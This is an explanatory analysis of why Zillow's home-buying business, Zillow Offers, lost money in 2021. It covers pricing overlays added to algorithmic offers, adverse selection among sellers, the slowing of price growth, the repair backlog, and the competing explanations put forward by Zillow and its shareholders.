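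The 74% figure can't apply to everyone who asked Zillow for a price. Barton told investors in November that, of the people who requested an offer and eventually sold their home, only about 10% sold to Zillow. The employee may have meant one region, or only owners who had reached a final offer.

### The objections inside Zillow

Parker and Putzier report that Zillow had hired more than 100 pricing analysts to check the algorithm's prices against comparable sales. These checks reduced the risk of overpaying but made it harder to buy many homes quickly and cheaply. The overlays limited what the analysts could do. The former analyst could change other values in the spreadsheet, but not the OCS value.

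He told his manager that the OCS was "screwing the value" of homes, but he said she never followed up. As the additions grew, other analysts complained to the machine-learning team on Slack. By his account, the team was "completely adamant" that the machine learning was working properly and that the OCS amounts were correct. Parker and Putzier's sources similarly said that complaints went largely unaddressed or were met with the reply that the model was working as intended.

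When the data scientist asked his superior whether Zillow was worried about overpricing, the superior replied that he didn't make the decisions and that the company was willing to take more risk than before. According to the renovations manager in the Southeast, local managers there said at regional meetings from May onwards that Zillow was overpaying on purpose, at the direction of its leadership.

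These answers contradict each other, and an analyst who objected could hear either one, depending on whom he asked. If the OCS amounts were correct, the analysts were valuing homes too low and Zillow was not overpaying. If Zillow was overpaying on purpose, the analysts' values were sound and the company had chosen to exceed them.

Zillow could have settled the matter by comparing the prices with and without the OCS value to what the homes later sold for. In the former employees' accounts, the closest thing to this test is the analyst's review of homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days. He always concluded that the home would have sold at his price and that the OCS value was the reason it hadn't.

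His reviews are weak evidence, even if he described them accurately. He was judging his own valuations, and because Zillow assessed him partly on their accuracy, he had a reason to blame the OCS. He also looked only at homes that had failed to sell. If an OCS value had correctly anticipated a price rise and the home had sold within a week, that home would not have appeared in his reviews.

### Whether the overlay was human judgement

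*Business Insider* wrote that its sources' accounts pointed to "the overexuberance of human managers" more than to a glitch in the algorithm. In its *Order* (2024) on whether the shareholders could sue as a class, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described "purchasing managers" who increased the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. The paragraphs of the complaint that the court cites describe systematic overlays and don't mention purchasing managers. One witness believed the pricing team had decided the overlays' values.

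Lambert (Fortune, 2022) puts more of the blame on the algorithm. The article says the algorithm had trouble with the overheated market of spring 2021, and cites analysts who said Zillow overpaid because it believed its own inflated numbers. That explanation doesn't fit the first months of 2021, when the numbers were too low, but it could describe the summer if the OCS was itself a model.

| Account | Who or what raised the offers | Basis |
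|---|---|---|
| Former pricing analyst, in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* | A fixed OCS value, which he believed was the machine-learning team's forecast for 60 to 90 days ahead | He saw the values in his spreadsheet but could give no specific basis for his belief about the forecast |
| Former data scientist, in the same complaint | An overlay on top of the spreadsheet price, with values set by the pricing team and the algorithms left alone | He attended planning meetings but forecast purchases and did not set prices |
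| Parker and Putzier | Automatic additions coded into the company's system, which routinely overruled analysts | Interviews with unnamed current and former employees |
| *Business Insider*, as quoted in the complaint | Overexuberant managers | Interviews with unnamed employees |
| U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington | Purchasing managers | A summary of the complaint, which does not use the phrase in the passages cited |
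| Fortune | An algorithm whose inflated numbers Zillow believed | Unnamed analysts |

The court's description summarizes what the shareholders alleged, so it is not additional evidence for their claims. Zillow had tried to discredit the former employees when it asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Order*, Judge Zilly (2022) decided that he could consider their statements because the complaint gave each person's job, responsibilities and dates of employment. At that stage, he had to accept the allegations as true.

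The analyst and the data scientist don't necessarily disagree. Zillow could have left its existing models unchanged while a separate program calculated how much to add to each offer. The name Offer Calibration System suggests such a program, and so do the uneven additions, since a uniform 4% increase would not add $75,000 to one offer and nothing to another. The machine-learning team's defence of the OCS is also easier to understand if one of the team's own models calculated the amounts.

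The analyst's belief that the OCS was a forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead is harder to accept as a full explanation. An extra $75,000 on an $800,000 home amounts to price growth of 3% a month for 90 days, a rate of 43% a year, on top of any growth already included in his spreadsheet price. A correction of that size must have contained something else, perhaps an adjustment for homes that the program treated as undervalued, or an amount meant to win over the seller.

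The data scientist's account leaves little doubt that people chose the general level of the offers, even if software chose the amount for each house. Management announced that offers would rise, and Zillow then raised them in several steps over about three months, by different amounts in different regions. The data scientist believed that a vice president responsible for offers and analytics had helped set the values. If he is right, managers judged the market and how much risk to take, and a program applied that judgement to individual homes.

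The analysts, who assessed individual homes, lost influence as a result. An analyst could still raise a price by $5,000 for a new kitchen missing from the records, but could not stop the system from adding $75,000 afterwards.

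## Which offers sellers accept, and why that magnifies errors

An offer that is too high costs an iBuyer money only if the owner accepts it, and owners are most likely to accept such offers. An owner knows about the damp basement and the neighbour's dogs from living in the house, and she can ask an agent what it would fetch. If Zillow offers less than that, she can list the house instead. So the homes Zillow bought were not a representative sample of the homes it priced.

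Economists call this adverse selection. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where several bidders estimate the value of the same thing and the winner has usually overestimated it. An iBuyer can suffer from the winner's curse even without a rival company, because the owner's option of listing the home works like a competing bid from someone who knows the house better.

The economist Gary Smith applied the idea to Zillow in Mind Matters' *Zillow’s House-Flipping Misadventure*. He imagined an algorithm with no overall bias whose estimates are generally within 5% of a home's market value. The company using it would still overpay on average, because sellers would accept the high offers and go to an agent when the offer was low. By the same reasoning, Zillow would have had this problem even though it found that Zestimates were about as likely to be too high as too low.

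### An example with 5% errors

Smith didn't calculate how much such a company would overpay, but a few assumptions are enough to do so. Suppose pricing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%. About two-thirds of offers are then within 5% of the home's true value (the price it would fetch in an ordinary sale today). Suppose also that every owner knows the true value and accepts any offer at or above it.

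With an unbiased model, half the owners accept, and the company overpays them by 4.0% of the home's value on average. The refused offers are too low by the same average amount, but the company gains nothing from them because it doesn't get the houses. Averaged over all offers, the overpayment is 2.0% of value.

More generally, if offers are too high by m on average and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the share of owners who accept is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average overpayment per offer made is m × Φ(m/σ) + σ × φ(m/σ), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Dividing this by the share who accept gives the average overpayment per home bought.

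| Valuation model | Overlay | Owners who accept | Overpayment per home bought | Overpayment per offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | None | 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Unbiased | 7% | 92% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| 7% too low | None | 8% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 7% too low | 7% | 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

If 1,000 owners have homes worth $387,600 each, Zillow's average resale price in 2021, the company buys 500 of the homes using the unbiased model and overpays by $7.7 million in total. With a 7% overlay, it buys 919 and overpays by $27.8 million, so purchases rise by 84% while the total overpayment rises to 3.6 times as much. About two-thirds of the added overpayment comes from paying more for the 500 homes the company would have bought anyway. The rest comes from the 419 additional homes, on which it overpays by about $15,600 each.

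If the model is 7% too low, perhaps because prices have been rising faster than its data reflects, the same 7% overlay only brings offers back to where an unbiased model would have put them. An overlay that corrects the model in one market can therefore be an expensive mistake in another. It can also become a mistake without anyone changing it, if price growth slows or engineers fix the model's lag. Even if some overlay was reasonable early in 2021, that wouldn't justify keeping it after growth slowed later in the year.

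Sellers' choices about which offers to accept also stop errors in different cities from cancelling out. Suppose the company makes 1,000 offers in Phoenix that are 7% too high on average, and 1,000 in Atlanta that are 7% too low. Across both cities, its offers are right on average, but it buys 919 homes in Phoenix and only 81 in Atlanta, and overpays by an average of 7.4%.

### What the example leaves out

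A 5% standard deviation understates the Zestimate's error. It implies a median error of about 3.4%, half the 6.9% that Zillow published for unlisted homes in June 2021. A normal distribution with a median error of 6.9% has a standard deviation of about 10%, and an unbiased model that inaccurate would overpay by an average of 8.2% on the homes it bought. On the other hand, Zillow's analysts corrected some of the errors before the company made an offer, and owners, who don't know exactly what their homes are worth, can't take advantage of errors they don't notice.

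Fees also affect which offers sellers accept. Smith put Zillow's average fee at around 7.5%, compared with 5% to 6% for an agent, so a seller who cared only about money would need an offer about 2% above the home's value to net as much as she would through an agent. The higher fee makes her less likely to accept, though Zillow can use it to pay for holding and reselling the house. To the seller, a lower fee is much like a higher offer. The 0.1% fee that Zillow charged a couple in Florida would have had about the same effect as an overlay of several per cent.

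A rival bidder makes the winner's curse worse. If a second iBuyer is equally accurate, makes independent errors and also bids for every home, each company buys from 37.5% of the owners and overpays by 4.5%, compared with 4.0% without a rival. The difference would be smaller if the companies' models were trained on similar data and so tended to make the same mistakes.

The sale prices used to train a valuation model may also carry a winner's curse. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026), a theoretical paper on how supply and demand set prices, argues that each recorded price is a winning bid, so a model trained on such prices learns to predict what the most optimistic buyer would pay. Its estimates may then push the next round of bids higher. The paper treats Zillow's losses as consistent with this but also with several other explanations. The bias may not matter much to an iBuyer in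 normal times, because it too resells to the highest bidder. It would matter more if there were fewer bidders by the time of the resale.

The biggest omission is owners who will accept less than their home is worth for a quick sale. Without them, an iBuyer could never buy a home for less than it was worth, however low its offers were.

### What iBuyers paid in five markets

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much sellers gave up, using deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County in suburban Atlanta. The data included about 6,000 iBuyer purchases. Zillow started buying only in 2018, so most of the evidence is about its rivals, especially Opendoor.

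They compared each purchase with other sales in the same zip code and quarter, adjusting for the size, age and other recorded features of the house. In the paper's 2022 revision, iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers, or about $9,000 on an average home, and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers. Their gross spread, the resale price minus the purchase price, was about 5% of the purchase price. iBuyers usually held a home for about 100 days.

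The low purchase prices might reflect defects missing from the records. Buchak and colleagues reply that such defects would have lowered the resale prices too, and that iBuyers seldom advertised renovations. This is a good argument against serious defects but a weaker one against small defects that the iBuyers fixed. According to one former employee, whose account is untested, Zillow's average repair bill was $8,000 to $10,000 before the cuts of 2021. If iBuyers' recorded purchase prices already had the cost of similar repairs deducted, those deductions could account for much of the $9,000.

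If we take the 3.6% at face value and assume every owner would give up that much for speed, a company with an unbiased model wins 76% of owners and overpays by only 2.0%. If it also lowers all its offers by 3.6%, it wins 50% and overpays by 0.4%. If it instead adds a 7% overlay, which is larger than the sellers' discount, it wins 98% and overpays by 7.2%.

This also makes acceptance rates hard to interpret. An employee reported a 74% acceptance rate for southern California. If sellers accept only offers at or above true value, a rate that high means the average offer is about 3% too high. If they would accept 3.6% less than true value for a faster sale, an unbiased model with no overlay would have slightly more than 74% of its offers accepted.

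### Why iBuyers avoided unusual houses

Buchak and colleagues also looked for signs that iBuyers feared adverse selection. Recorded features, location and date explained 83% of the variation in the prices iBuyers paid, but only 68% of the variation in sales that didn't involve an iBuyer. Ordinary buyers seem to price things that aren't in the records but that sellers also know about, such as a good view or a badly kept house next door.

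To find out which houses are hard to price from records, the researchers fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and measured its errors. The errors were largest for older houses and those on large plots. In 2018, when iBuyers had about 5% of the market, they were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to buy a house if its expected pricing error was 10 percentage points larger. They bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of houses.

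iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they bought, which is better evidence of adverse selection than their avoidance of unusual houses. An iBuyer might avoid such houses simply because it dislikes risk or expects to wait longer for a buyer. Risk alone would make the returns on them more variable without necessarily lowering the average.

The researchers built a simulation to measure how much this limits the business. In it, some houses need repairs that the owner knows about and the iBuyer may miss. They set it to match the 2018 data, including iBuyers' market share of just under 5%. When they removed the iBuyers' ability to tell good houses from bad ones, that share fell to just above 1%.

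An iBuyer can't easily solve the problem by inspecting more carefully, because inspection takes time. When the researchers raised the time the simulated iBuyer needed to close a purchase from 15 days to 25, its share fell below 1%. Nearly all its customers were impatient sellers, who had little reason to accept a discount from a slow buyer. Lower offers protect the company only up to a point, since the owners of sound houses are the first to refuse them. The remaining sellers have worse houses on average, which can force the company to lower its offers again.

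Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, later wrote for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can make an iBuyer's market share collapse. That figure comes from a later version of the paper and isn't directly comparable with Zillow's published median errors. But it is close enough to them to suggest that basing offers for unusual homes on the Zestimate, without the analysts' corrections, would have been risky.

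*The Impact of iBuying is About More Than Just Racial Disparities* (Slaughter, Brown and Weber, 2024) analysed more than 50,000 property transactions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to study the fairness of iBuyers' dealings rather than adverse selection.

### Adverse selection in a hot market

When houses sell quickly, an iBuyer can resell its purchases more easily, but sellers lose their main reason to accept a discount. If an owner can sell through an agent in a month, a two-week sale to an iBuyer saves her little time. Owners of sound houses then mostly list them with agents, and the iBuyer is left with owners who have noticed that it has offered more than their house is worth.

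Buchak and colleagues simulated a market in which the typical house sells in 30 days instead of about 90. The iBuyers' market share fell almost to zero. Of the few houses they still bought after judging them sound, about 80% needed repairs.

In June 2021, the median home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues concluded that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes, and declined to guess why Zillow bought many more.

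Stanford's business school reported that Amit Seru, another of the researchers, wasn't surprised when Zillow Offers closed. In December 2020, well before the closure, the working paper described how hard it is to price homes quickly and accurately, but the passage applying this to Zillow first appeared in the 2022 revision. The simulation assumes a stable market, so it can't show how much of Zillow's loss came from adverse selection and how much from a bad forecast of price growth.

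### What refused offers can't show

Stan Humphries, Zillow's chief analytics officer, had defended its pricing by pointing out that homes whose owners refused an offer sold for within 1% of the offered price.

The comparison can look better as a company's pricing gets worse. In the example where owners decide only on price, the offers they refuse from the unbiased model are 4.0% too low on average. Adding the 7% overlay reduces that gap to 2.3%, because only owners who received unusually low estimates still refuse. But the overpayment on the homes the company buys rises from 4.0% to 7.8%.

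Real owners also refused offers for other reasons. Many were probably just curious about the price or preferred to use an agent. By Barton's count, Zillow bought only about 10% of the homes whose owners requested an offer and later sold.

Suppose 1,000 owners request an offer and later sell. 800 of them would never sell to Zillow, and the other 200 accept any offer at or above true value. An unbiased model with 5% errors buys 100 homes and overpays by 4.0% on average, or about $15,500 per home. The other 900 homes sell for an average of about 0.4% more than Zillow offered. These invented numbers match both Barton's 10% and Humphries's figure of less than 1%, so Humphries's figure could have been accurate even if Zillow overpaid for the homes it bought.

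With the same 1,000 owners, a 7% overlay would make the refused offers about 6.8% too high on average, and the comparison would show this. The company can therefore use refused offers to detect an error common to all its offers, provided most owners refuse for reasons other than price, but not to measure how much more it overpays because of which owners accept. Humphries's figure also dates from February 2021, before the overlays that former employees describe. Only resales could show how much the company was overpaying that summer, and most of those were still months away.

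## When price growth slowed: how the overpayment built up and showed

American house prices kept rising through the summer and autumn of 2021, but more slowly than before. The slowdown hurt Zillow because it had priced its purchases for a faster rise and, according to former employees, had also added an overlay. The company noticed the problem late because its main measure of profit covered only the homes it had already resold, and many of the others were still waiting for repairs.

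### Prices rose more slowly but did not fall

The Case-Shiller index, the usual measure of American house prices, compares successive sales of the same houses. S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes it every month. The table below combines figures from *S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller Index Reports 19.5% Annual Home Price Gain In September* (2021) and *S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller Index Reports 19.1% Annual Home Price Gain in October* (2021). The five cities are those where Zillow was buying homes by the end of 2018.

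| Price change | August | September | October | Year to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +1.2% | +1.0% | +0.8% | +19.1% |
| Phoenix | +2.2% | +1.7% | +1.1% | +32.3% |
| Las Vegas | +2.2% | +1.5% | +1.5% | +25.5% |
| Atlanta | +1.9% | +1.9% | +1.3% | +21.3% |
| Charlotte | +1.5% | +1.8% | +1.5% | +22.5% |
| Denver | +0.9% | +0.4% | +0.2% | +20.3% |

In October, prices fell in only one of the 20 cities in the index, Minneapolis, where they dropped 0.1%. But growth had slowed. National prices had risen by an average of 1.5% a month over the year to September, and Phoenix prices by 2.4%. By October both were growing at about half those rates.

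Some of the slowdown was seasonal. GlobeSt's *S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller Continues to Slow* (2021) pointed out that between 2006 and 2019 the index fell by an average of 0.43% in October. Although that average includes the housing crash, October 2021 was still strong for the time of year. After seasonal adjustment, national growth was 1.4% in August, 1.2% in September and 1.0% in October. Zillow noted a 1.1% rise in November, after it had closed Zillow Offers.

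The number of homes sold had changed more sharply. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reported a Bank of America analysis of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have bought most. Year-over-year growth in sales of these homes fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% by the autumn. The May figure exaggerates the boom because the pandemic had briefly frozen the market in spring 2020. But sales of homes under $250,000 also weakened, from level with a year earlier in May to 23% lower in September.

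On the call announcing the closure, Zelman & Associates analyst Ryan McKeveny said home prices were "still going up, albeit at a much slower pace". According to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, he asked how much of the swing in Zillow's margins came from its forecasts and how much from the market. Barton answered that it was "forecasting volatility".

### Why the index came too late

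Zillow couldn't have learned of the slowdown from the Case-Shiller index in time. Each monthly figure is a three-month average. The property blog Calculated Risk (2021) explained in *Case-Shiller* that the "August" figure covers prices from June, July and August, so August itself gets only a third of the weight. S&P then takes almost two more months to publish the figure.

*S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller Index Reports Record High 19.7% Annual Home Price Gain* (2021), published on 28 September, was the last release of the index before Zillow stopped signing contracts on 18 October. It covered July, when annual growth was still accelerating, from 18.7% in June to 19.7%. On 26 October, eight days after the halt, *Annual Home Price Gains Remained High In August* (2021) put national growth at 19.8%, unchanged from the month before. The national rate first slowed in the September figures, after 14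 months of acceleration, as GlobeSt's *Housing Market's Growth Shows More Signs of Slowing* (2021) reported. Those figures came out at the end of November, four weeks after Zillow Offers began closing.

Zillow had much fresher data than this. Barton had said in February 2019, "We see all the data in real time as it's coming in." The company saw new listings and price cuts on its own website, and it knew what it had paid for each of its homes.

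### Why the second quarter looked so good

On 5 August 2021 Zillow reported unit economics of 576 basis points for the second quarter, nearly three times the upper guardrail. The figure was accurate but contained little information about the prices Zillow was offering that summer.

Zillow resold 2,086 homes in the second quarter. It had 1,422 in stock at the start of April, so it had bought up to about two-thirds of the resold homes before the quarter began. It bought the rest during the quarter, but often on offers made weeks earlier. According to the former data scientist, the first Gross Pricing Overlay came about a month before the quarter ended. A home bought with that overlay would count in the second-quarter result only if Zillow bought, repaired and listed it and closed the resale within that month.

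The prices of some of the homes may have included the smaller OCS additions that the former pricing analyst first saw in March. If his figures are right, these additions at first averaged about $1,000 across all offers, or roughly 26 basis points on a typical home. That would have made little difference to a result of 576 basis points.

Zillow's managers knew the margin wouldn't last. Parker told investors in August that the housing market's contribution was "temporal in nature", and the company told shareholders in a letter that homes bought in the second half of the year would earn closer to the guardrail. It was unclear from the 576 basis points how far the margin on new purchases had already fallen.

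Sales in the third quarter were not much more informative. Zillow began July with 3,142 homes and resold 3,032 during the quarter, so every home it sold could have been bought before July. Of the 9,680 homes it bought between July and September, at least 6,648 were still unsold at the end of the quarter. Large numbers of the summer's purchases did not enter the unit economics until the fourth quarter. In November Barton forecast a loss of 500 to 700 basis points for that quarter, and the actual loss was 619.

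Write-downs show losses earlier because they cover unsold homes. But they depend on Zillow's own forecast of resale prices, so if that forecast was too high, Zillow would miss the loss there too.

The data scientist's team ran a dashboard called Goals Pacing, which compared requests for offers, accepted offers and completed purchases with the company's targets. By his untested account, the team updated it daily and every Zillow Offers executive had access to it. A manager who raised offers in June could soon see more owners accepting them, but the cost of those offers would take months to appear.

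### How the repair backlog grew

Zillow had to repair homes before reselling them, and by the summer it was running short of contractors. Most information about the repair backlog comes from former employees quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, and their accounts have not been tested at trial.

Zillow had cut the rates it paid and the amount of work it ordered for each house. *Business Insider* reported that contractors who used to handle a few Zillow jobs at a time, worth tens of thousands of dollars in total, now had to take on up to dozens a month for a few thousand dollars each. This meant managing more sites over a wider area and buying materials for many small repairs. The renovations manager in the Southeast said some contractors also refused jobs limited to touching up paint, because the finished house looked unprofessional and they didn't want their company's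 name on it.

The former renovation superintendent knew of at least five contractors in his part of the South who stopped working for Zillow because they couldn't make money. Contractors who turned down a job had to give Zillow a reason. His new employer, a general contractor, told Zillow that its rates were too low.

Contractors were leaving just as Zillow needed far more of them. In the southeastern manager's market, about 300 homes were normally at some stage of renovation. In June 2021 about 700 were waiting for work, and by September about 1,000 were. The same manager had heard of another southern market with 400 homes waiting. In one of the southwestern manager's areas, hundreds of homes stood empty for months.

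When Zillow stopped signing contracts in October, Wacksman blamed a "labor- and supply-constrained economy". An employee in southern California told *Business Insider* that Project Ketchup had caused much of the problem. Both explanations are probably partly right. Contractors were scarce, but a company that pays them less than its rivals do will run short first, and Opendoor was still open for business that week. The number of homes Zillow bought may have mattered more than the rates it paid contractors. In the southwestern manager's areas, where the number of homes to renovate had roughly quadrupled, Zillow would have needed far more contractors even at its old rates.

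According to the former employees, Zillow's managers knew about the backlog well before October. The southeastern manager recalled efforts to find more contractors as early as April or May, and a plan in July or August to relax the requirements for them, for example by accepting lower insurance cover. The southwestern manager remembered employees asking Barton about the backlog on a call in July or August, and said Barton mentioned slowing or stopping purchases to clear it. Zillow kept signing contracts to buy homes for at least another month and a half.

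### What a day's delay cost

Employees gave three figures for the daily cost of holding an unsold home. The southwestern manager said $100, *Business Insider*'s source said about $225, and the southeastern manager recalled his boss putting it at about $300. The shareholders' lawyers averaged the three to get $208 and multiplied it by 9,700 homes, for a total of about $2 million a day. On that basis, holding the homes for an extra 30 days would cost Zillow more than $60 million.

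That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every home was delayed and averages figures that may not cover the same expenses. The higher rates are also hard to believe. At $225 a day, an average home would cost $82,000 a year to hold, or 21% of its price. According to *Business Insider*'s source, the $225 included borrowing costs, taxes, insurance and maintenance. But Zillow's Homes segment paid $64 million of interest in 2021 on an average stock of roughly 5,000 homes, or about $35 per home per day. The remaining $190 would come to almost $70,000 a year for taxes, insurance and maintenance on a house worth less than $400,000. Unless the figure also included staff and other overheads, a rate near $100 a day seems more likely.

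### A late sale in a slower market

Suppose Zillow correctly values a home at $400,000 and expects prices to grow by 1.5% a month, the national average over the year to September. It plans to resell the home after four months for about $424,500. Prices instead grow by 0.5% a month, a slowdown about as large as Phoenix's between August and October. After four months the home is worth about $408,100, or $16,500 less than planned. The guardrail on a $400,000 home is $8,000, so this error alone is about twice what Zillow was prepared to lose.

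Now suppose the repairs start late and the sale takes 60 days longer. At $225 a day, the delay costs $13,500. But the home also gains value during those two months, and how much depends on the market.

| | Prices grow 1.5% a month | Prices grow 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value after four months | $424,500 | $408,100 |
| Value after six months | $437,400 | $412,200 |
| Extra holding costs for 60 days | $13,500 | $13,500 |
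| Shortfall against the plan, sold on time | $0 | $16,500 |
| Shortfall against the plan, sold 60 days late | $700 | $25,900 |

While prices were rising by 1.5% a month, the gain in value almost covered the cost of the delay. At 0.5% a month, the delay costs about $9,400 after that gain, and the total shortfall is more than three times the guardrail. At the more plausible $100 a day, the shortfall is still about $18,400. If Zillow had also raised its offer with a 4% overlay, it would have lost about $17,000 more.

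Rising prices may be one reason the backlog didn't seem urgent at first. In the spring, a house that sat empty for two months gained value nearly as fast as it ran up costs, even at $225 a day. By the autumn, price gains no longer came close to covering those costs, and Zillow owned about seven times as many homes as it had at the end of March.

### The warning signs in order

Zillow's analysts were the first to find evidence that the company was overpaying for homes. Three banks later found it too, by examining homes that Zillow had listed for sale.

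| When | Who | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably from late spring or summer 2021 | A Zillow pricing analyst | His own homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days | Each would have sold at his price without the OCS addition |
| 4 October | RBC Capital Markets | 32 Phoenix-area homes listed by Zillow | Price cuts suggested that Zillow had bought many homes for too much |
| 31 October | KeyBanc Capital Markets | Homes listed by Zillow in several cities | 66% had asking prices below cost, by 4.5% on average |
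| Reported 3 November | Bank of America | More than 300 homes listed by Zillow in several cities | An expected loss of 2% at current asking prices |

The former pricing analyst gave no dates for his look-back reviews. If the OCS began in March, a home bought with it could not have been on the market unsold for 60 days before May, and probably not before the summer. His conclusions were weak evidence but a good reason to check more homes.

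RBC's sample was small and came from a single area. A price cut shows only that the first asking price was too high, which can happen even if the company bought the house cheaply. BTIG, another financial firm, disagreed with RBC's forecast the same day. It expected third-quarter revenue from home sales to be at or above the top of Zillow's range, which had a midpoint of $1.45 billion. Zillow sold 3,032 homes that quarter. At the year's average price, those sales would bring in about $1.18 billion, so RBC seems to have been right about the quarter.

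Two weeks later, when Zillow stopped signing contracts, RBC called the news "noise, if not a positive long-term sign", because it suggested that more owners than expected wanted to sell to Zillow. But a rush of sellers can also mean that a company is paying too much. Piper Sandler, an investment bank, wondered whether the pricing algorithm was working properly, and BTIG said that its data on Zillow's margins was "not encouraging".

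KeyBanc tested this more directly by comparing Zillow's asking prices with what it had paid. The asking price was below the purchase price for 93.4% of homes in Phoenix, 92.6% in nearby Mesa and 94.3% in San Diego. Phoenix prices had risen by about 5% between July and October, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, so if Zillow had paid the market price for a house there in July, it should have been able to ask for more in October. The index is a three-month average and could miss a very recent dip. A company in a hurry to sell may also ask for less than a house is worth, and Zillow was in a hurry by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zillow's flipping halt marks major collapse in housing push* described its attempt to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion. Still, it is hard to explain why more than nine in ten homes were listed below their purchase price unless Zillow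 had overpaid.

Bank of America tracked Zillow's asking prices over time. According to Kahn, Zillow first listed the homes at an average of 5% more than it had paid, then cut many of the prices several times, by an average of about 6% in total. That would leave the asking price slightly below cost, in line with the average loss of 2% that the bank expected Zillow to make. In Austin, Zillow was asking 7% less than it had paid. KeyBanc's average loss of 4.5% is larger than Bank of America's because it seems to describe only the two-thirds of homes priced below cost. The two results agree if Zillow was asking about 3% more than cost for the others.

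Kahn also cited the bank's comparison of Zillow's purchase prices in Austin with the same houses' previous sale prices, from up to four years earlier. Zillow's prices were higher by 27% a year, while Austin prices in general had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. This is weaker evidence of overpaying, because some of the earlier buyers may have renovated, and a house last sold in 2020 would have risen in price mostly during the boom.

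All three banks' samples included only homes that were on the market. Fairly priced homes sell quickly and drop out of such samples, which makes the results look worse. On the other hand, the samples left out homes still waiting for repairs. Many of these were bought during the summer, when, according to former employees, the overlays were largest.

### What Zillow could have seen earlier

Zillow could have run KeyBanc's test months before KeyBanc did. It knew each home's purchase price and set the asking price, so it could have compared the two on the day it listed the home. If the data scientist's dates are right, homes with the first Gross Pricing Overlay would have started to reach the market in July. By August, Zillow could have checked whether their asking prices covered its costs. Price cuts would have followed within weeks.

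Zillow also had a way to spot slower price growth before it resold the homes. According to the data scientist, it had raised its offers in the spring after tracking price gains between offer and closing. It could have used the same tracking in August and September to see that its forecasts were now too high. He didn't describe anyone using the tracking to lower offers.

The backlog was even easier to see. The southwestern manager checked it daily in a reporting system that staff updated almost continuously and executives could also open. On 13 September, Wacksman was still telling an investor conference about "record demand" for Zillow Offers.

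Mike DelPrete told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "Zillow missed the off-ramp," comparing the company to a driver who sees brake lights ahead and doesn't slow down in time. Zillow also couldn't stop buying quickly, because it had already agreed to buy thousands more homes. Those homes accounted for most of the further losses it forecast for the fourth quarter.

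## What caused the loss: the model, the managers or the market

Zillow blamed its losses on house prices that it couldn't forecast. Its shareholders blame managers who raised offers to buy more homes. Or perhaps any company holding billions of dollars' worth of houses on thin margins would have lost money when the market turned. Zillow's results, and those of its rivals in the same months, count against the simplest version of each explanation.

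### Zillow's explanation: prices it could not forecast

On the day of the closure, Zillow told investors it had been unable to predict prices to "a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in". The remark appears in *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2024), the order in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let the shareholders sue as a class.

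The best evidence for this explanation is that Zillow was wrong in both directions within a year. Its forecasts were too low over the winter and too high in the summer, and in November it expected larger losses than it went on to make. Between the second and fourth quarters, its average result per home went from a gain of 5.76% of the sale price to a loss of 6.19%. Zillow had meant to keep this result within a band four percentage points wide, but it moved by almost 12.

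Barton also argued that continuing to grow would bring "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility". At his goal of 5,000 homes a month, Zillow would have resold 15,000 a quarter, worth about $5.8 billion at the average price of 2021. A loss of 619 basis points on those homes would be about $360 million, two-thirds of what Zillow's advertising business earned before tax in all of 2021. Barton told investors that he could have blamed freak events, adjusted the models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more such shocks.

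This is a good reason to close the business, but prices kept rising, so it is a weaker explanation of why the homes bought that summer lost so much. Zillow didn't say what growth it had expected. If it had assumed that prices would keep rising by 1.5% a month, their average over the year to September, it would have expected growth of 4.6% from August to October. Prices actually rose by 3.0%, so homes would have sold for about 1.5% less than planned. The same calculation for Phoenix gives a shortfall of 2.1%. If Zillow had instead assumed the spring's national pace of about 2% a month, the shortfall would have been about 3%.

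All of these figures are well below the 6.2% that Zillow lost per home in the fourth quarter. The Case-Shiller index averages three months of sales, so the real slowdown may have been sharper than they show. Even so, if Zillow's forecast was reasonable, the slowdown alone would probably not explain a loss that large.

Zillow may have counted the overlays as part of its forecasting. When it asked the court to dismiss the case in 2022, its lawyers argued that there was "no distinction" between adjusting the pricing models and using the Gross Pricing Overlay and OCS, as Judge Thomas Zilly recorded in *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). On that view, an overlay that turned out too high was a bad forecast, and Barton's and the shareholders' explanations partly describe the same mistake.

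### The shareholders' explanation: managers who raised the offers

Kessler Topaz, one of the law firms representing the shareholders, calls Zillow Offers a "reckless and undisclosed bet" in *Zillow Group, Inc*. The firm alleges that managers wanted more homes, raised offers well above the prices their own staff and software had produced, and hid this from investors.

Unlike a forecasting error alone, this explains why KeyBanc found Zillow listing about two-thirds of its homes for less than it had paid while prices in nearly every large city were still rising.

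The shareholders allege that Zillow applied overlays to buy more homes instead of fixing its algorithms to predict price growth, according to a 2024 summary of their case by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Both sides therefore accept that the model had trouble with the 2021 market. They disagree about whether the overlays were a reasonable response and about what Zillow should have told investors.

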